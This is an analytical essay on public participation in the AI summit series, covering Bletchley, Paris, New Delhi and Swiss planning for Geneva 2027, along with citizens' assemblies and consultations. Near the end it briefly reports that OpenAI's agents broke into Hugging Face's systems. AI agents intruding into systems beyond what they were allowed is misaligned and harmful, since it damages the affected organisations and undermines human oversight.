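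Others had similar ideas at the time. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) reported on 24 October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the world to respond faster to AI than it had to climate change. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Rishi Sunak said that the world should take inspiration from the climate panel. He promised that the following week he would propose "a truly global expert panel" to publish a "State of AI Science report". Also on 26 October, according to Verdict, the UN announced its own 39-member advisory body on AI governance.

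A day later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea from the Financial Times more fully. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

When the government last updated its summary, its own proposal had been public for twelve days. Officials evidently had access to the Prime Minister's speech, because the summary repeats his description of the new AI Safety Institute almost word for word. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak told the closing session on 2 November that he had proposed the panel "last week", and again credited the climate panel as the inspiration. He did not mention the consultation in that passage.

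The summary is therefore no evidence that the consultation led to the report, though the dates don't entirely rule out influence. Michelle Donelan held a roundtable with civil society around the end of August, and the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy held their events on 11 and 12 October, a few days before the date on the draft. Someone at one of these meetings could have suggested an international review of the evidence, but the Academy's published note is mostly about near-term risks and regulation. The techUK and Royal Society events came too late to be the source if officials wrote the proposal at the same time as the draft.

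Company leaders are another possible source of the idea. Frontier AI companies had been in talks with Sunak's representatives since early September, and several prominent people in the industry clearly liked the idea. But nothing published shows that they suggested it to the government, and the government may have encouraged them to support it. The two plans resemble each other, but this is weak evidence that one came from the other, because both copied the climate panel. It would be stronger evidence if the British plan shared the more unusual features of the industry's version. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted companies to report to the panel, and the fuller proposal included estimates of when AI would reach certain technical milestones. Milligan and Deutsch mention neither feature in their account of the British plan.

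The idea was probably older than all of this. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, said Sunak had "revived a bad idea". The climate panel was also an obvious model, so a civil servant could have thought of the report without anyone's help. Even if a participant did ask for it on 11 October, the summit would very likely have launched it without that request.

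The consultation may still have been useful, because officials who had just heard hundreds of people disagree about the risks would have been more confident that the world needed a common account of the evidence. But most people wouldn't say that participants shaped a decision if they only confirmed what officials already thought. The minutes of the October meetings, or an earlier draft of the British proposal, might change this conclusion.

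### Who tends to get influence

Research on participation suggests that organisers hear some groups much more than others. Fung describes a bias towards better-off participants, which Fiorino also reported in North Carolina's water planning. Meetings about crime or sewers can attract poorer residents, because these problems are less urgent for the wealthy, but consultations on AI governance are unlikely to do the same.

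Taking part doesn't guarantee influence either. Arnstein reported that only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities programme had reached a significant degree of power-sharing with residents. In all but one of those 15, residents had forced the city to share power by making angry demands. She also cited a federal staff study from the summer of 1968, which found that the residents who took part tended to come from the upwardly mobile working class. The unemployed, the young and the poorest were much less likely to be represented.

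In Philadelphia, for example, the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. A spokesman threatened a neighbourhood protest, so officials gave the leaders a couple of weeks to suggest changes. The residents rewrote the section on citizen participation, and the city included their version word for word. They gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the text could still be changed and one can compare the two versions.

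Arnstein's figures suggest that cities rarely shared power unless somebody made them, but we can't tell from them how often protest worked, because she doesn't say how many of the other 60 or so cities also had angry residents. Philadelphia's residents also had leverage, since the city wanted a federal grant that their opposition could have put at risk. A rights group that threatens to boycott an AI summit has much less leverage than they did, or than the companies had over the EU's code of practice.

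### The participation paradox

After the New Delhi summit, four people from the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance described a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. They wrote that the terms of inclusion in New Delhi were granted rather than negotiated.

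They blame the way the summits work. The series has no permanent secretariat, no system for tracking each summit's commitments, and no standard procedure for including outside contributions in the outcome. Organisations often don't know who will host next or how to take part, so they react late to plans others have made.

Their description matches the record, although it is less of a paradox than it sounds. A host gives up some control over the text when it lets outsiders help draft it, but very little when it puts them on a panel. A host under pressure to be more inclusive will therefore probably offer panel places first. More invitations may even make it easier to refuse outsiders a role in drafting, because the host can point to all the people who spoke.

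The two organisations' own experience in India is a little more positive than their general verdict. They say they helped shape the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI, but that broader participation did little to connect civil society with decisions. Both can be true, because companies made those commitments outside the text that governments negotiated. They also claim that wider engagement helped bring equity, sovereignty and the democratisation of AI into the summits' discussions. That claim is harder to accept without more evidence, because India had its own reasons for wanting wider access to AI.

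Defenders of the present system can answer that influence on a declaration is too narrow a measure. People who attend a summit meet officials, find allies and learn how the negotiations work, which may help them later. Fung's account of participation allows for such indirect effects. His example is the American commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks. Congress created it to advise lawmakers, but Fung thought its influence came mainly from the enormous public interest in its final report. After Bletchley, the Dutch digital minister was among those who said they wanted more trade unionists at future summits. The open letter, which had failed to change Bletchley's guest list, may have helped to persuade her.

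This answer is partly right, and Tritter and McCallum's point about participation as a goal supports it. An organisation that spent much of its travel budget on New Delhi can reasonably decide that the contacts alone were worth the money. But participants in almost any failed consultation could claim that its influence is still to come. They can make the claim testable by saying in advance what they expect to change, and by when. The Global Network Initiative and its partner had published a brief with nine priorities for future summits by March 2026, about five months before the Swiss cabinet announced its plans for the Geneva summit. After June 2027, anyone can compare the brief with what that summit produced, and check whether the Swiss or other governments already wanted the same things.

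## Should a summit on AI safety seek broad input at all?

Some researchers and officials think that listening to more people could make a safety summit worse, though most complaints about the summits assume that the hosts should have done so. They disagree about both how many subjects belong on the agenda and how many people should influence the result, and a host can limit one without limiting the other. In *The AI Summit Series*, for example, Velasco wanted the summits to concentrate on the most advanced AI but also suggested planning committees on which companies, civil society and other groups would have equal representation, with governments keeping the final decision.

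### The case for a narrow process

Severe AI risks are technically difficult. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that work on these risks needs close involvement from technical and security experts. For example, an open call for views won't settle whether a model gives an amateur real help with a pathogen, because that depends on laboratory steps most people have never heard of. But knowing those steps isn't enough to decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and the organisers of the San Francisco conference had to ask who should set that threshold.

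The next premise is that only a few states and companies control the most advanced systems. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit, argued on this basis that the companies invited should be those building the most powerful models, according to Tech Monitor. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed permanently dividing the summits into two tracks. A core track on advanced AI would bring together leading AI countries and companies, with the companies perhaps as observers. A second track, on AI in the public interest, would be open to more participants. The memo has 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio and people from Google DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, though not all of them endorse every recommendation.

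The memo lists fifteen countries and the EU as possible members of the core track, none of them in Africa or Latin America. These governments need to be there, because a promise to test frontier models achieves little without the countries where companies build them. But an engineered disease would spread beyond their borders, so people elsewhere have a claim to be heard too.

Small meetings are also supposed to reach agreement faster. Velasco and colleagues thought that universal membership could dilute a summit's focus and make agreement harder. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported a similar worry about the UN from an expert workshop held before Bletchley. Several people at the workshop still wanted Britain to invite China, because global rules would probably fail without it. One disagreed, arguing that China's presence could make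 the summit less productive. Britain invited China, accepting some extra friction for the chance of a more useful agreement.

However, this premise applies to the people who have to agree to the text, and consultation respondents don't have to. It is a good reason to keep the decision track small, but it has little bearing on the engagement track, except that officials need time to read submissions.

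The last premise, that a wider agenda crowds out the hardest risks, is more convincing. Velasco pointed out that ministers and chief executives already attend the G7, the G20 and several other meetings, and can't engage deeply with many subjects at one summit. She was writing before the Paris summit, for which France had made safety part of one of five workstreams. If each workstream had received equal time, safety would have had less than a fifth of the summit. According to the 2025 memo, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a precedent for a narrow scope, and succeeded partly because its scope was clear.

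A summit with a narrow agenda can still consult a wide range of people. One confined to AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, could learn a lot from hospital managers, who know how long a ward can keep working without its computers.

### The case for breadth

Advocates of a broad process reply that "safety" is partly a judgment about what people value. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares AI with medicines, air travel and food, where it thinks safety includes public trust and protecting things people care about, such as affordable food. That definition is too broad. Most people would call unaffordable food a serious problem but not a safety problem, and a summit on everything people value would cover too much to have a workable agenda. But someone still has to decide which losses matter most, and computer scientists have no special authority to do so.

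The second argument is that affected people know about harms that developers miss. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that Bletchley's focus on major developers was based on the assumption that governments and corporations knew enough to understand the harms. Denver's planners made the same mistake about poor residents and their local shops until the residents corrected them. The argument is strongest for systems already in use, because people have experience of them, whereas nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

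It's harder to show that agreements without public support do not last. The consensus at Bletchley had weakened badly fifteen months later, after Americans had elected a president with different priorities. The leaders there may have gone further than their voters wanted. Public support may help an agreement survive, but it is evidently not enough, since the consensus weakened even though the self-selected people who answered the French consultation wanted stronger oversight.

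Governments may also be more committed to texts they helped to write. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues for fair representation because AI affects societies differently, and reports that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the declaration from a summit held in Africa. Only 12 African countries endorsed the New Delhi text. The difference may reflect African governments' involvement in the first text, but that declaration also came with a proposed $60 billion investment fund, which would have made it more attractive.

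A narrow guest list may favour the companies that governments might need to regulate. Carrier warned that the Bletchley summit could become a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry". Clifford denied that he was helping large companies shut out their competitors. He said developers of potentially dangerous systems should face greater scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

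Clifford had a point, since governments can't scrutinise companies without talking to them. But someone without a commercial interest also has to take part, and has to know enough to contradict the companies. The core track that Velasco and colleagues proposed includes leading AI companies but gives civil society no equivalent place, even though they write that civil society brings "essential perspectives".

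JD Vance, the US Vice President, was suspicious of the large companies too. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, recounts his argument that established companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from new competitors. Carrier wanted to involve more people in making the rules, whereas Vance wanted fewer rules.

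### Why safety receded at Paris

At the Paris summit, the agenda widened, ten times as many people came as had been planned for Bletchley, and the final statement contained little about severe risks. This seems to confirm the fears of those who prefer a narrow process, but wider participation is only one possible cause. France also wanted to promote its AI industry, and the United States had changed its policy.

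Involving more governments certainly made agreement harder, as CSIS noted. In Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Renaissance Numérique says that when so many countries draft a text, they often end up with a very weak statement or even platitudes. That may explain the vague declaration, but not the summit's programme, which the French could set without other governments' agreement.

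According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around Paris on security threats and company safety frameworks, and the organisers relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The programme also included no follow-up on the safety frameworks companies had promised in Seoul.

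Participants in both French consultations asked for stronger oversight of AI, which suggests that they did not push safety aside. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on extreme risks, also published recommendations for the summit three months beforehand, with separate advice for the United States, China and others.

Most campaigners on present harms were also displeased with the outcome. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement didn't adequately address "real-world risks and harms" either. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, had criticised Bletchley for emphasising hypothetical future risks. After Paris, its directors, Müller and Spielkamp, complained in *AI Action Summit in Paris* about the enthusiasm for ever larger models and looser regulation. They welcomed the attention to sustainability and the Current AI foundation,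 but dismissed the French government's coalition for sustainable AI as window-dressing because it contained no enforceable obligations.

Tasioulas and colleagues were more positive. They called the move away from existential threats towards work, rights and sustainability "a welcome shift", but they too considered the summit a missed opportunity. Advocates of a broader agenda gained some wording and a few initiatives, but little that would constrain anyone.

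France's own aims seem to explain the summit's treatment of safety better than the public consultation or President Trump's election does. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. His envoy, Anne Bouverot, said "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", as quoted in The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. The French had placed safety under "trust" before the consultation opened and before Americans voted in November 2024, so neither can have caused that choice.

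American policy affected the outcome. Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States refused to sign the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a Times report that the Americans had stipulated that it not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. If this is right, American pressure could explain why the statement avoided the most severe risks.

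But the French ignored at least one of these demands. They kept the environment in the declaration, which had "sustainable" and "the planet" in its title, and the Americans still did not sign. So the French could resist when they cared enough. They may have given way on existential risk because they didn't much want to discuss it either. An early draft with the Americans' comments would show who removed what.

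In *The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), Neil Ross thinks wider forces had limited what France could achieve almost since Bletchley. That is plausible, since other governments were moving the same way. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*. France's own aims still best explain the agenda and the programme, American policy explains the missing signature and perhaps some of the missing words, and the consultations are the least likely cause of any of these.

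However, the broad agenda probably made it easier for France to sideline safety. Doing so at a summit devoted to safety would have looked absurd, but with five themes, the hosts could give safety a small place and call the result balanced. Partnership on AI defends the wider scope because it encouraged side events on topics from the safety of frontier models to workers' voices. Safety researchers could speak at those events, but the leaders did not attend them.

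### Present harms and extreme risks

At a summit, people who stress extreme risks and people who stress present harms compete for a place on the agenda. They often sound as if they disagree about the facts, and some do, but a person can believe both that AI may cause a catastrophe and that a biased system is wrongly denying people loans today.

The best-known case for putting extreme risks first is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of prominent people signed in May 2023. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The reasoning is that governments can correct an unfair benefits system after it fails, though too late for some of its victims, but might get no second chance after losing control of a very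 capable AI. Even a small probability of that could justify a good deal of a summit's time. Discussing such a risk internationally also makes sense because no country can protect itself alone.

The best argument for focusing on present harms is that governments already know about them and still do too little. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, one academic said after the Bletchley summit that researchers had already developed ways to deal with the known risks. The academic added that "Frontier AI should not be used as an excuse" to avoid regulating today's systems. Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, made a similar argument in London on the first day of the summit, asking whether it was not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health care plan.

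Harris was right to point out what is at stake for one person, but used "existential" in a different sense. The question doesn't show that a summit should spend equal time on both problems. Nor does the possibility of extinction show that extreme risks should take up all of its time, since an extra hour of discussion may achieve very little if governments can't agree on what to do. AlgorithmWatch made a stronger objection, that the choice of subject determines who gets attention, and therefore power. A summit on AI-assisted bioweapons will naturally turn to model developers and security officials for advice, while one on automated welfare decisions would need to hear from claimants.

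Several people have tried to join the two agendas. The chair's summary at Bletchley recorded a wish to tackle both with equal urgency. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted one broad idea of safety to cover them. After Paris, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the next summit to deal with AI's risks, the coming economic transitions, and the need for democracies to keep their lead. According to Tech Policy Press, the term "AI safety" came to cover so much because policymakers, embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them, chose a phrase that could mean almost anything.

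Ó hÉigeartaigh thought recombining the agendas in New Delhi would be a mistake. He expected tension between the communities and, at best, watered-down results, so he preferred a separate process for safety and security. Such a process would need American support, which he thought would be easier to get for rules that applied only to the most advanced models. The New Delhi declaration was watered down, but this is weak evidence for his view, because the governments there left out both "risk" and "rights" and so hardly tried to combine the agendas.

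His proposal would protect time for extreme risks, but it would also move decisions about those risks to meetings that most affected people are even less likely to hear about.

### Broad input on goals, narrow input on means

One compromise is to ask the public what AI policy should protect and which risks are tolerable, and to ask specialists how to meet those goals. The public might say that no company should release a model that gives amateurs significant help in making a biological weapon. Biologists and engineers would then design the tests and safeguards.

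The two-track proposal is similar but divides the work by subject, so the core group would decide both the goals and the means for severe risks. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that a focus on advanced AI might create "artificial divisions", but thought its unusual challenges justified a dedicated track. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues renewed the proposal after New Delhi in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), so that growing public engagement would not take away from work on frontier AI.

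The main problem with the compromise is that technical choices include decisions about goals. Suppose that in a laboratory exercise 5% of amateurs succeed without a model's help and 10% succeed with it. The model has doubled their chance of success but added only five percentage points. Specialists can measure both figures, but they can't tell from the measurements alone whether the help is "significant". They also have to decide how sure to be before blocking a model. Demanding strong proof may let a dangerous model through, while acting on weak evidence may delay one that would have helped doctors.

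Whoever decides which questions are technical has a lot of power. A company that wants a lenient threshold would benefit from describing the threshold as a matter for engineers. The public's instructions may be too general to prevent this, as was the French vote for common ethics and governance. Specialists could bring the difficult choices back to the wider group, explain the drawbacks of each option and ask again. That would take several rounds, and a host would have to begin before governments had settled the text.

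## What other designs have been tried, and what is planned for Geneva 2027?

Specialists who want to take a hard choice back to the public need people with enough time to understand it. One option is a deliberative panel, a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot or quota, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Panel members answer after questioning experts and arguing with one another, while people in an open consultation give the views they already hold, often in a sentence or two. Specialists could reasonably ask a panel how much help a model may give an amateur before its developer has to withhold it.

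None of the first four summit hosts seems to have commissioned such a panel. The three closest examples all came from organisations outside government.

| | People's Panel on AI | People's AI Stewardship Summits | Citizens' Assembly on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | London, 2023, beside the Bletchley summit | Five British cities, ending in London in July 2025 | French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 |
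| Who commissioned it | Connected by Data | Royal Academy of Engineering | EPFL AI Center |
| Members | About a dozen | Local people, alongside experts and entrepreneurs | 40 |
| Time | Several days | One day in London | Four days |
| Result | Recommendations | A ranking of priorities | 20 proposals |
| Government bound to answer | No | No | No |

### From 7,000 letters to 40 people

The Swiss assembly is the best documented of the three. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university near Lausanne, organised it with researchers at the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly chosen people, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent each person a survey about AI, and 734 answered. Of these, 177 said they were interested in the assembly and free on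 all four days.

The organisers then held a weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political views, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them. For example, about 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university-level education, but only 15 of the final 40 did. Their chance of selection was about 17%, compared with 28% for the other volunteers.

The lottery corrected some of the imbalance. People on the right of the political scale made up 11% of those who answered the survey, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. But only 2.5% of the people who got a letter volunteered, and no weighting can show what the others would have said. The organisers noted that the 40 participants, who gave up two weekends to discuss AI policy, were regular voters with a strong civic commitment.

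A lottery is still much harder to manipulate than an open call. A company or campaign can ask 500 supporters to fill in an online form, but it can't make the statistical office invite them.

### Four days at EPFL

On the first day the members got to know each other, agreed rules for discussion and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center. They also met two members of parliament, Isabelle Chappuis and Gerhard Andrey. On the second day they questioned Salathé again, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and worked out which problems mattered most. They chose eight groups of issues by vote.

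Two weeks later they cut the eight issues to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate topic. Five working groups each took one issue and wrote objectives for it. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where it had to choose. Facilitators edited the wording on a large screen while the members watched, which made it hard for anyone to soften the text afterwards.

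The 20 proposals are more specific than most of what the French public had voted for online. The members wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label certifying that a human made something, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. Some of these would be hard to carry out. The levy, for instance, would require showing that a particular provider's AI caused a particular job loss.

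The members also asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL and the Swiss open model Apertus among their examples. EPFL had organised the assembly and supplied its main speaker, whose introduction covered open models and Swiss initiatives. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right about the funding, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out. Organisers could reduce the risk of a one-sided briefing by having an outside committee that includes some critics choose the speakers.

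The briefing may also have affected how the assembly treated severe risks. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control, although the members wrote in their preamble that they wanted limits on AI systems' power to decide for themselves. The speakers may have drawn the members' attention elsewhere, or the members may have preferred problems that Swiss politicians could do something about.

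By the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before. Salathé's talks may have corrected some misconceptions, or four days among people who work on AI may have made the technology seem friendlier, but the change alone doesn't show which.

The EPFL AI Center and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the assembly. The organisers addressed half of the process to "policymakers", but no policymaker had promised to reply. The organisers describe the proposals as a working basis for later debate.

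### A vote with stickers

The British events were closer to workshops than to panels. The Royal Academy of Engineering held them in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool and Swansea before the last one, on health and transport, in London on 14 July 2025. *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025), the Academy's record of the London day, doesn't explain how the Academy recruited the members of the public.

Nick Jennings, an AI researcher who runs Loughborough University, gave the opening talk. The participants then listed their hopes, fears and uncertainties, discussed what government and industry should do, and made posters of the future they wanted. Specialists also presented real cases. A surgeon asked whether the participants would let a machine operate on them without human control, and most said not yet. The participants wanted independent regulators "with teeth" and a government that would resist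 corporate capture.

One participant objected to the white humanoid robots on Jennings's slides because such pictures can mislead people about what AI is. Jennings answered that he had included them deliberately, to make people think about these assumptions. The exchange shows one advantage of meeting in person, since somebody filling in a form can't challenge the person who wrote it.

At the end, each participant got five stars to stick on eight statements, which the Academy had written from comments at the four earlier events. AI that supports human decisions instead of replacing them came first with 52 stars, followed by AI that reduces inequality with 42 and trustworthy AI with 36. Those 130 stars must have come from at least 26 people. As in the New Haven show of hands that Sherry Arnstein described, people were voting on things that almost nobody opposes. A choice between faster scan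 results and a doctor's review of every scan would have been more informative.

The Academy said it would use the results in its own work with engineers, founders and policymakers. It also supports engineering start-ups, and its enterprise director welcomed the events as an opportunity for founders to meet the "end users of the technology". This makes the events partly market research, though they are useful to both founders and users.

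The People's Panel was smaller still, with about a dozen members of the public. Connected by Data, one of the three organisations that coordinated the open letter against Bletchley, brought them to the AI Fringe, where they attended events, discussed what they had heard and agreed recommendations. Like the rest of the Fringe, the panel came too late to influence the summit's agenda. Because of its campaigning, Connected by Data also had an interest in showing that a panel could work.

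Deliberation costs far more per person than an online form. The Swiss assembly took 160 days of its members' time and required facilitators, speakers, a venue and the 7,000 letters. An international version would also need interpreters and travel. The EPFL AI Center doesn't give a total cost.

Despite that effort, an organiser hears from very few people. The Swiss assembly had 40 members, eight of them from the small canton of Jura. A panel this small can show which arguments persuade people once they know more, but it can't measure public opinion. A host could compare the conclusions of several panels before relying on them.

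### What the Swiss had decided before they asked

Switzerland has released some of its internal papers on the Geneva summit, so its early thinking is easier to trace than that of previous hosts.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Federal Council backs a summit in Geneva |
| 23 March 2026 | Online workshop on a "citizens' track" |
| 1 April | Invitation-only roundtable in Zurich |
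| 10 April | Deadline for the online call for input |
| 13 April | The organisers submit their report to the government |
| 6–10 July | The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva |
| 12 August | The Federal Council announces the theme, priorities and delegate |
| 2 October | Members of all groups in the National Council call for a focus on extreme risks |
| 19 November | The Federal Council publishes its willingness to accept motions on extreme risks |
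| 1 December | "Road to Geneva" roundtable in Bengaluru |
| 21–22 June 2027 | The summit |

Two departments, UVEK (environment, transport, energy and communications) and EDA (foreign affairs), proposed to the cabinet in June 2025 that Switzerland host an AI summit. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) contains the proposal and a later progress report. The departments wanted to present Switzerland as a strong place for AI innovation and encourage Swiss companies to use the technology. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position in digital diplomacy, because UN headquarters was trying to move some of this work to New York. They were also concerned about discrimination and the unequal distribution of computing power.

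The departments also wrote that a Geneva summit would show Switzerland's commitment to global governance that promotes both trust and innovation. Fourteen months later, the Federal Council chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The public call for input came in between, so the theme's basic idea predates the call.

UVEK and EDA say that by June 2025 they had already spoken to some outsiders, including the canton of Geneva, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, the telecoms company Swisscom, IBM and the business association digitalswitzerland. Several had offered help, which the government needed because it planned to spend about 5 million francs, compared with the 43 million it thought Britain had spent on Bletchley. To save money, the departments proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government and leaving the surrounding programme to others. They also needed about 2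 million francs from elsewhere in the administration or from outside, and warned that Switzerland could not host the summit without it.

By the time of their progress report, they had pledges of 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations, civil society institutions and universities. They required each funder to have a sufficient connection to Switzerland, and said they would treat all interested organisations equally.

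The estimated cost had risen to about 6 million francs by August 2026, when the Swiss Federal Council added a rule that sponsors' money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". This is the right rule, but outsiders can't check that it is followed without knowing who paid, how much they gave and what they asked for. A sponsor also may not need to ask for anything. A company that wants more Swiss firms to use AI, for example, already shares one of the government's aims for the summit.

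### The Zurich roundtable and the online call

The roundtable on 1 April took place at GenAI Zürich, a conference on applied AI. Applicants needed a conference ticket and the organisers' approval, according to GenAI Zürich. This favoured people who were already attending an industry event.

*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a report to the government by the organisers, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, lists the participants. They included staff from Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Swisscom, about a dozen academics, a think tank and a group that teaches girls to code. There was no trade union or consumer organisation.

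The online call was open to anyone, but it was short and began from the government's aims. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's form, *Shape Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), reminded respondents that the summit should reinforce Switzerland's position as a research and innovation hub and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. The organisers set a deadline of Friday 10 April, in time for a government meeting the following Monday. They had received 55 submissions by the time they wrote their report, 52 of them with substantive answers.

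The Chatham House rule covered both the roundtable and the submissions, so the organisers published people's names but not who had said what. This probably helped officials and company staff speak frankly, but it also hides possible conflicts of interest. One of the 15 recommendations is that Switzerland close its gap in graphics processors certified for sensitive work. The Swiss business director of Nvidia, which makes such processors, attended the roundtable and answered the online call. The recommendation may be sound, but readers of the report can't tell whether it came from him or from someone with no stake in selling processors, such as a hospital researcher.

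He wasn't the only person who contributed twice. At least eight names appear in both lists, including those of Amazon's representative and an EPFL professor. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace treat the roundtable and the submissions as two sources that "converge" and present their agreement as a finding, but some of that agreement comes from people who contributed to both.

The questions also influenced the answers. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at the communications office BAKOM, first asked what Switzerland's particular strengths were, and the report's first major finding is that Switzerland has strong institutions and technology.

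The suggestions about process were more independent of the government's interests. Participants wanted inclusion to be real rather than symbolic, and asked the organisers to explain how they set agendas and chose whom to invite. Respondents proposed faster visas and financial compensation for people from poorer countries. Others suggested citizens' assemblies, two months after the EPFL AI Center had published the results of one. They also wanted the government to set up a system before the summit for following up on its results.

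The five recommended priorities were trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian law, and help for smaller states. The list did not include catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Some roundtable participants wanted less "risk rhetoric" and more attention to resilience and good practice.

The organisers submitted the report on 13 April to the Plateforme Tripartite, a government forum for discussing digital policy with outsiders. By the four tests set out earlier, the exercise left a fairly good record, but the theme was largely settled and the government doesn't seem to have published a reply. In August, the Federal Council said it wanted initiatives with a lasting effect beyond the summit, as the participants had. Almost every summit host wants the same, so this is weak evidence of influence.

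### The Road to Geneva

BAKOM promises consultations under the "Road to Geneva" programme that will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The list doesn't include ordinary members of the public. Outside organisations run many of the events, as the departments had planned when they set the budget. In *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*, the association digitalswitzerland invited its whole network to take part and show its innovations at a side event.

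Some pre-events may have little to do with the summit's text. On 1 December, Indian and Swiss organisers brought officials, researchers and technology experts together in Bengaluru to discuss shared computing and data. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* describes possible joint research projects and longer partnerships. These could be worthwhile, but they are mostly bilateral, and ministers could agree a declaration in Geneva without anyone mentioning them.

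The government has been clearer about what it wants from the ministers. In September, Albert Rösti said the summit should above all make Switzerland more attractive to AI companies, and then advance international cooperation with minimal regulation, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) adds that he wants a joint declaration, which governments would develop further a year later. He thought companies should mostly set their own standards, and that Swiss direct democracy could limit the risks without heavy regulation. That might work for a biased hiring system used in Zurich, but it is hard to see how a Swiss referendum would help with a dangerous model trained in California.

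### Parliament asks for more on extreme risks

Pressure for a different agenda grew in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. ICT4Peace founder Daniel Stauffacher, who had co-hosted the April roundtable, argued in the newspaper NZZ in September that the time had come for Switzerland to act on extreme AI risks, and he spoke on the same subject in China in November (ICT4Peace, *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The report he had helped deliver in April did not make these risks a priority, so the consultation's conclusions were out of date within half a year.

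On 2 October, members of every group in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, called on the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that they wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, and thought Switzerland should do more than be a good host. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) presented the call as growing pressure on Rösti's preference for light rules. Two of the members quoted, Andrey and Chappuis, had spoken to the citizens' assembly a year earlier. A few days later, Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that 30 members of the two chambers had formed a group on AI.

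Unlike a roundtable, parliament can instruct the government to act, provided both chambers pass a motion. The government has to state its position before they vote. The most ambitious motion, from Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, called on the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from very capable AI. The Federal Council shared part of the concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

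The government was more willing to accept milder motions. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, these would have it work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They would also have it support an international network for independent evaluation and verification. On 19 November the Federal Council said it was ready to accept them, but gave no reasons. The National Council was to decide next.

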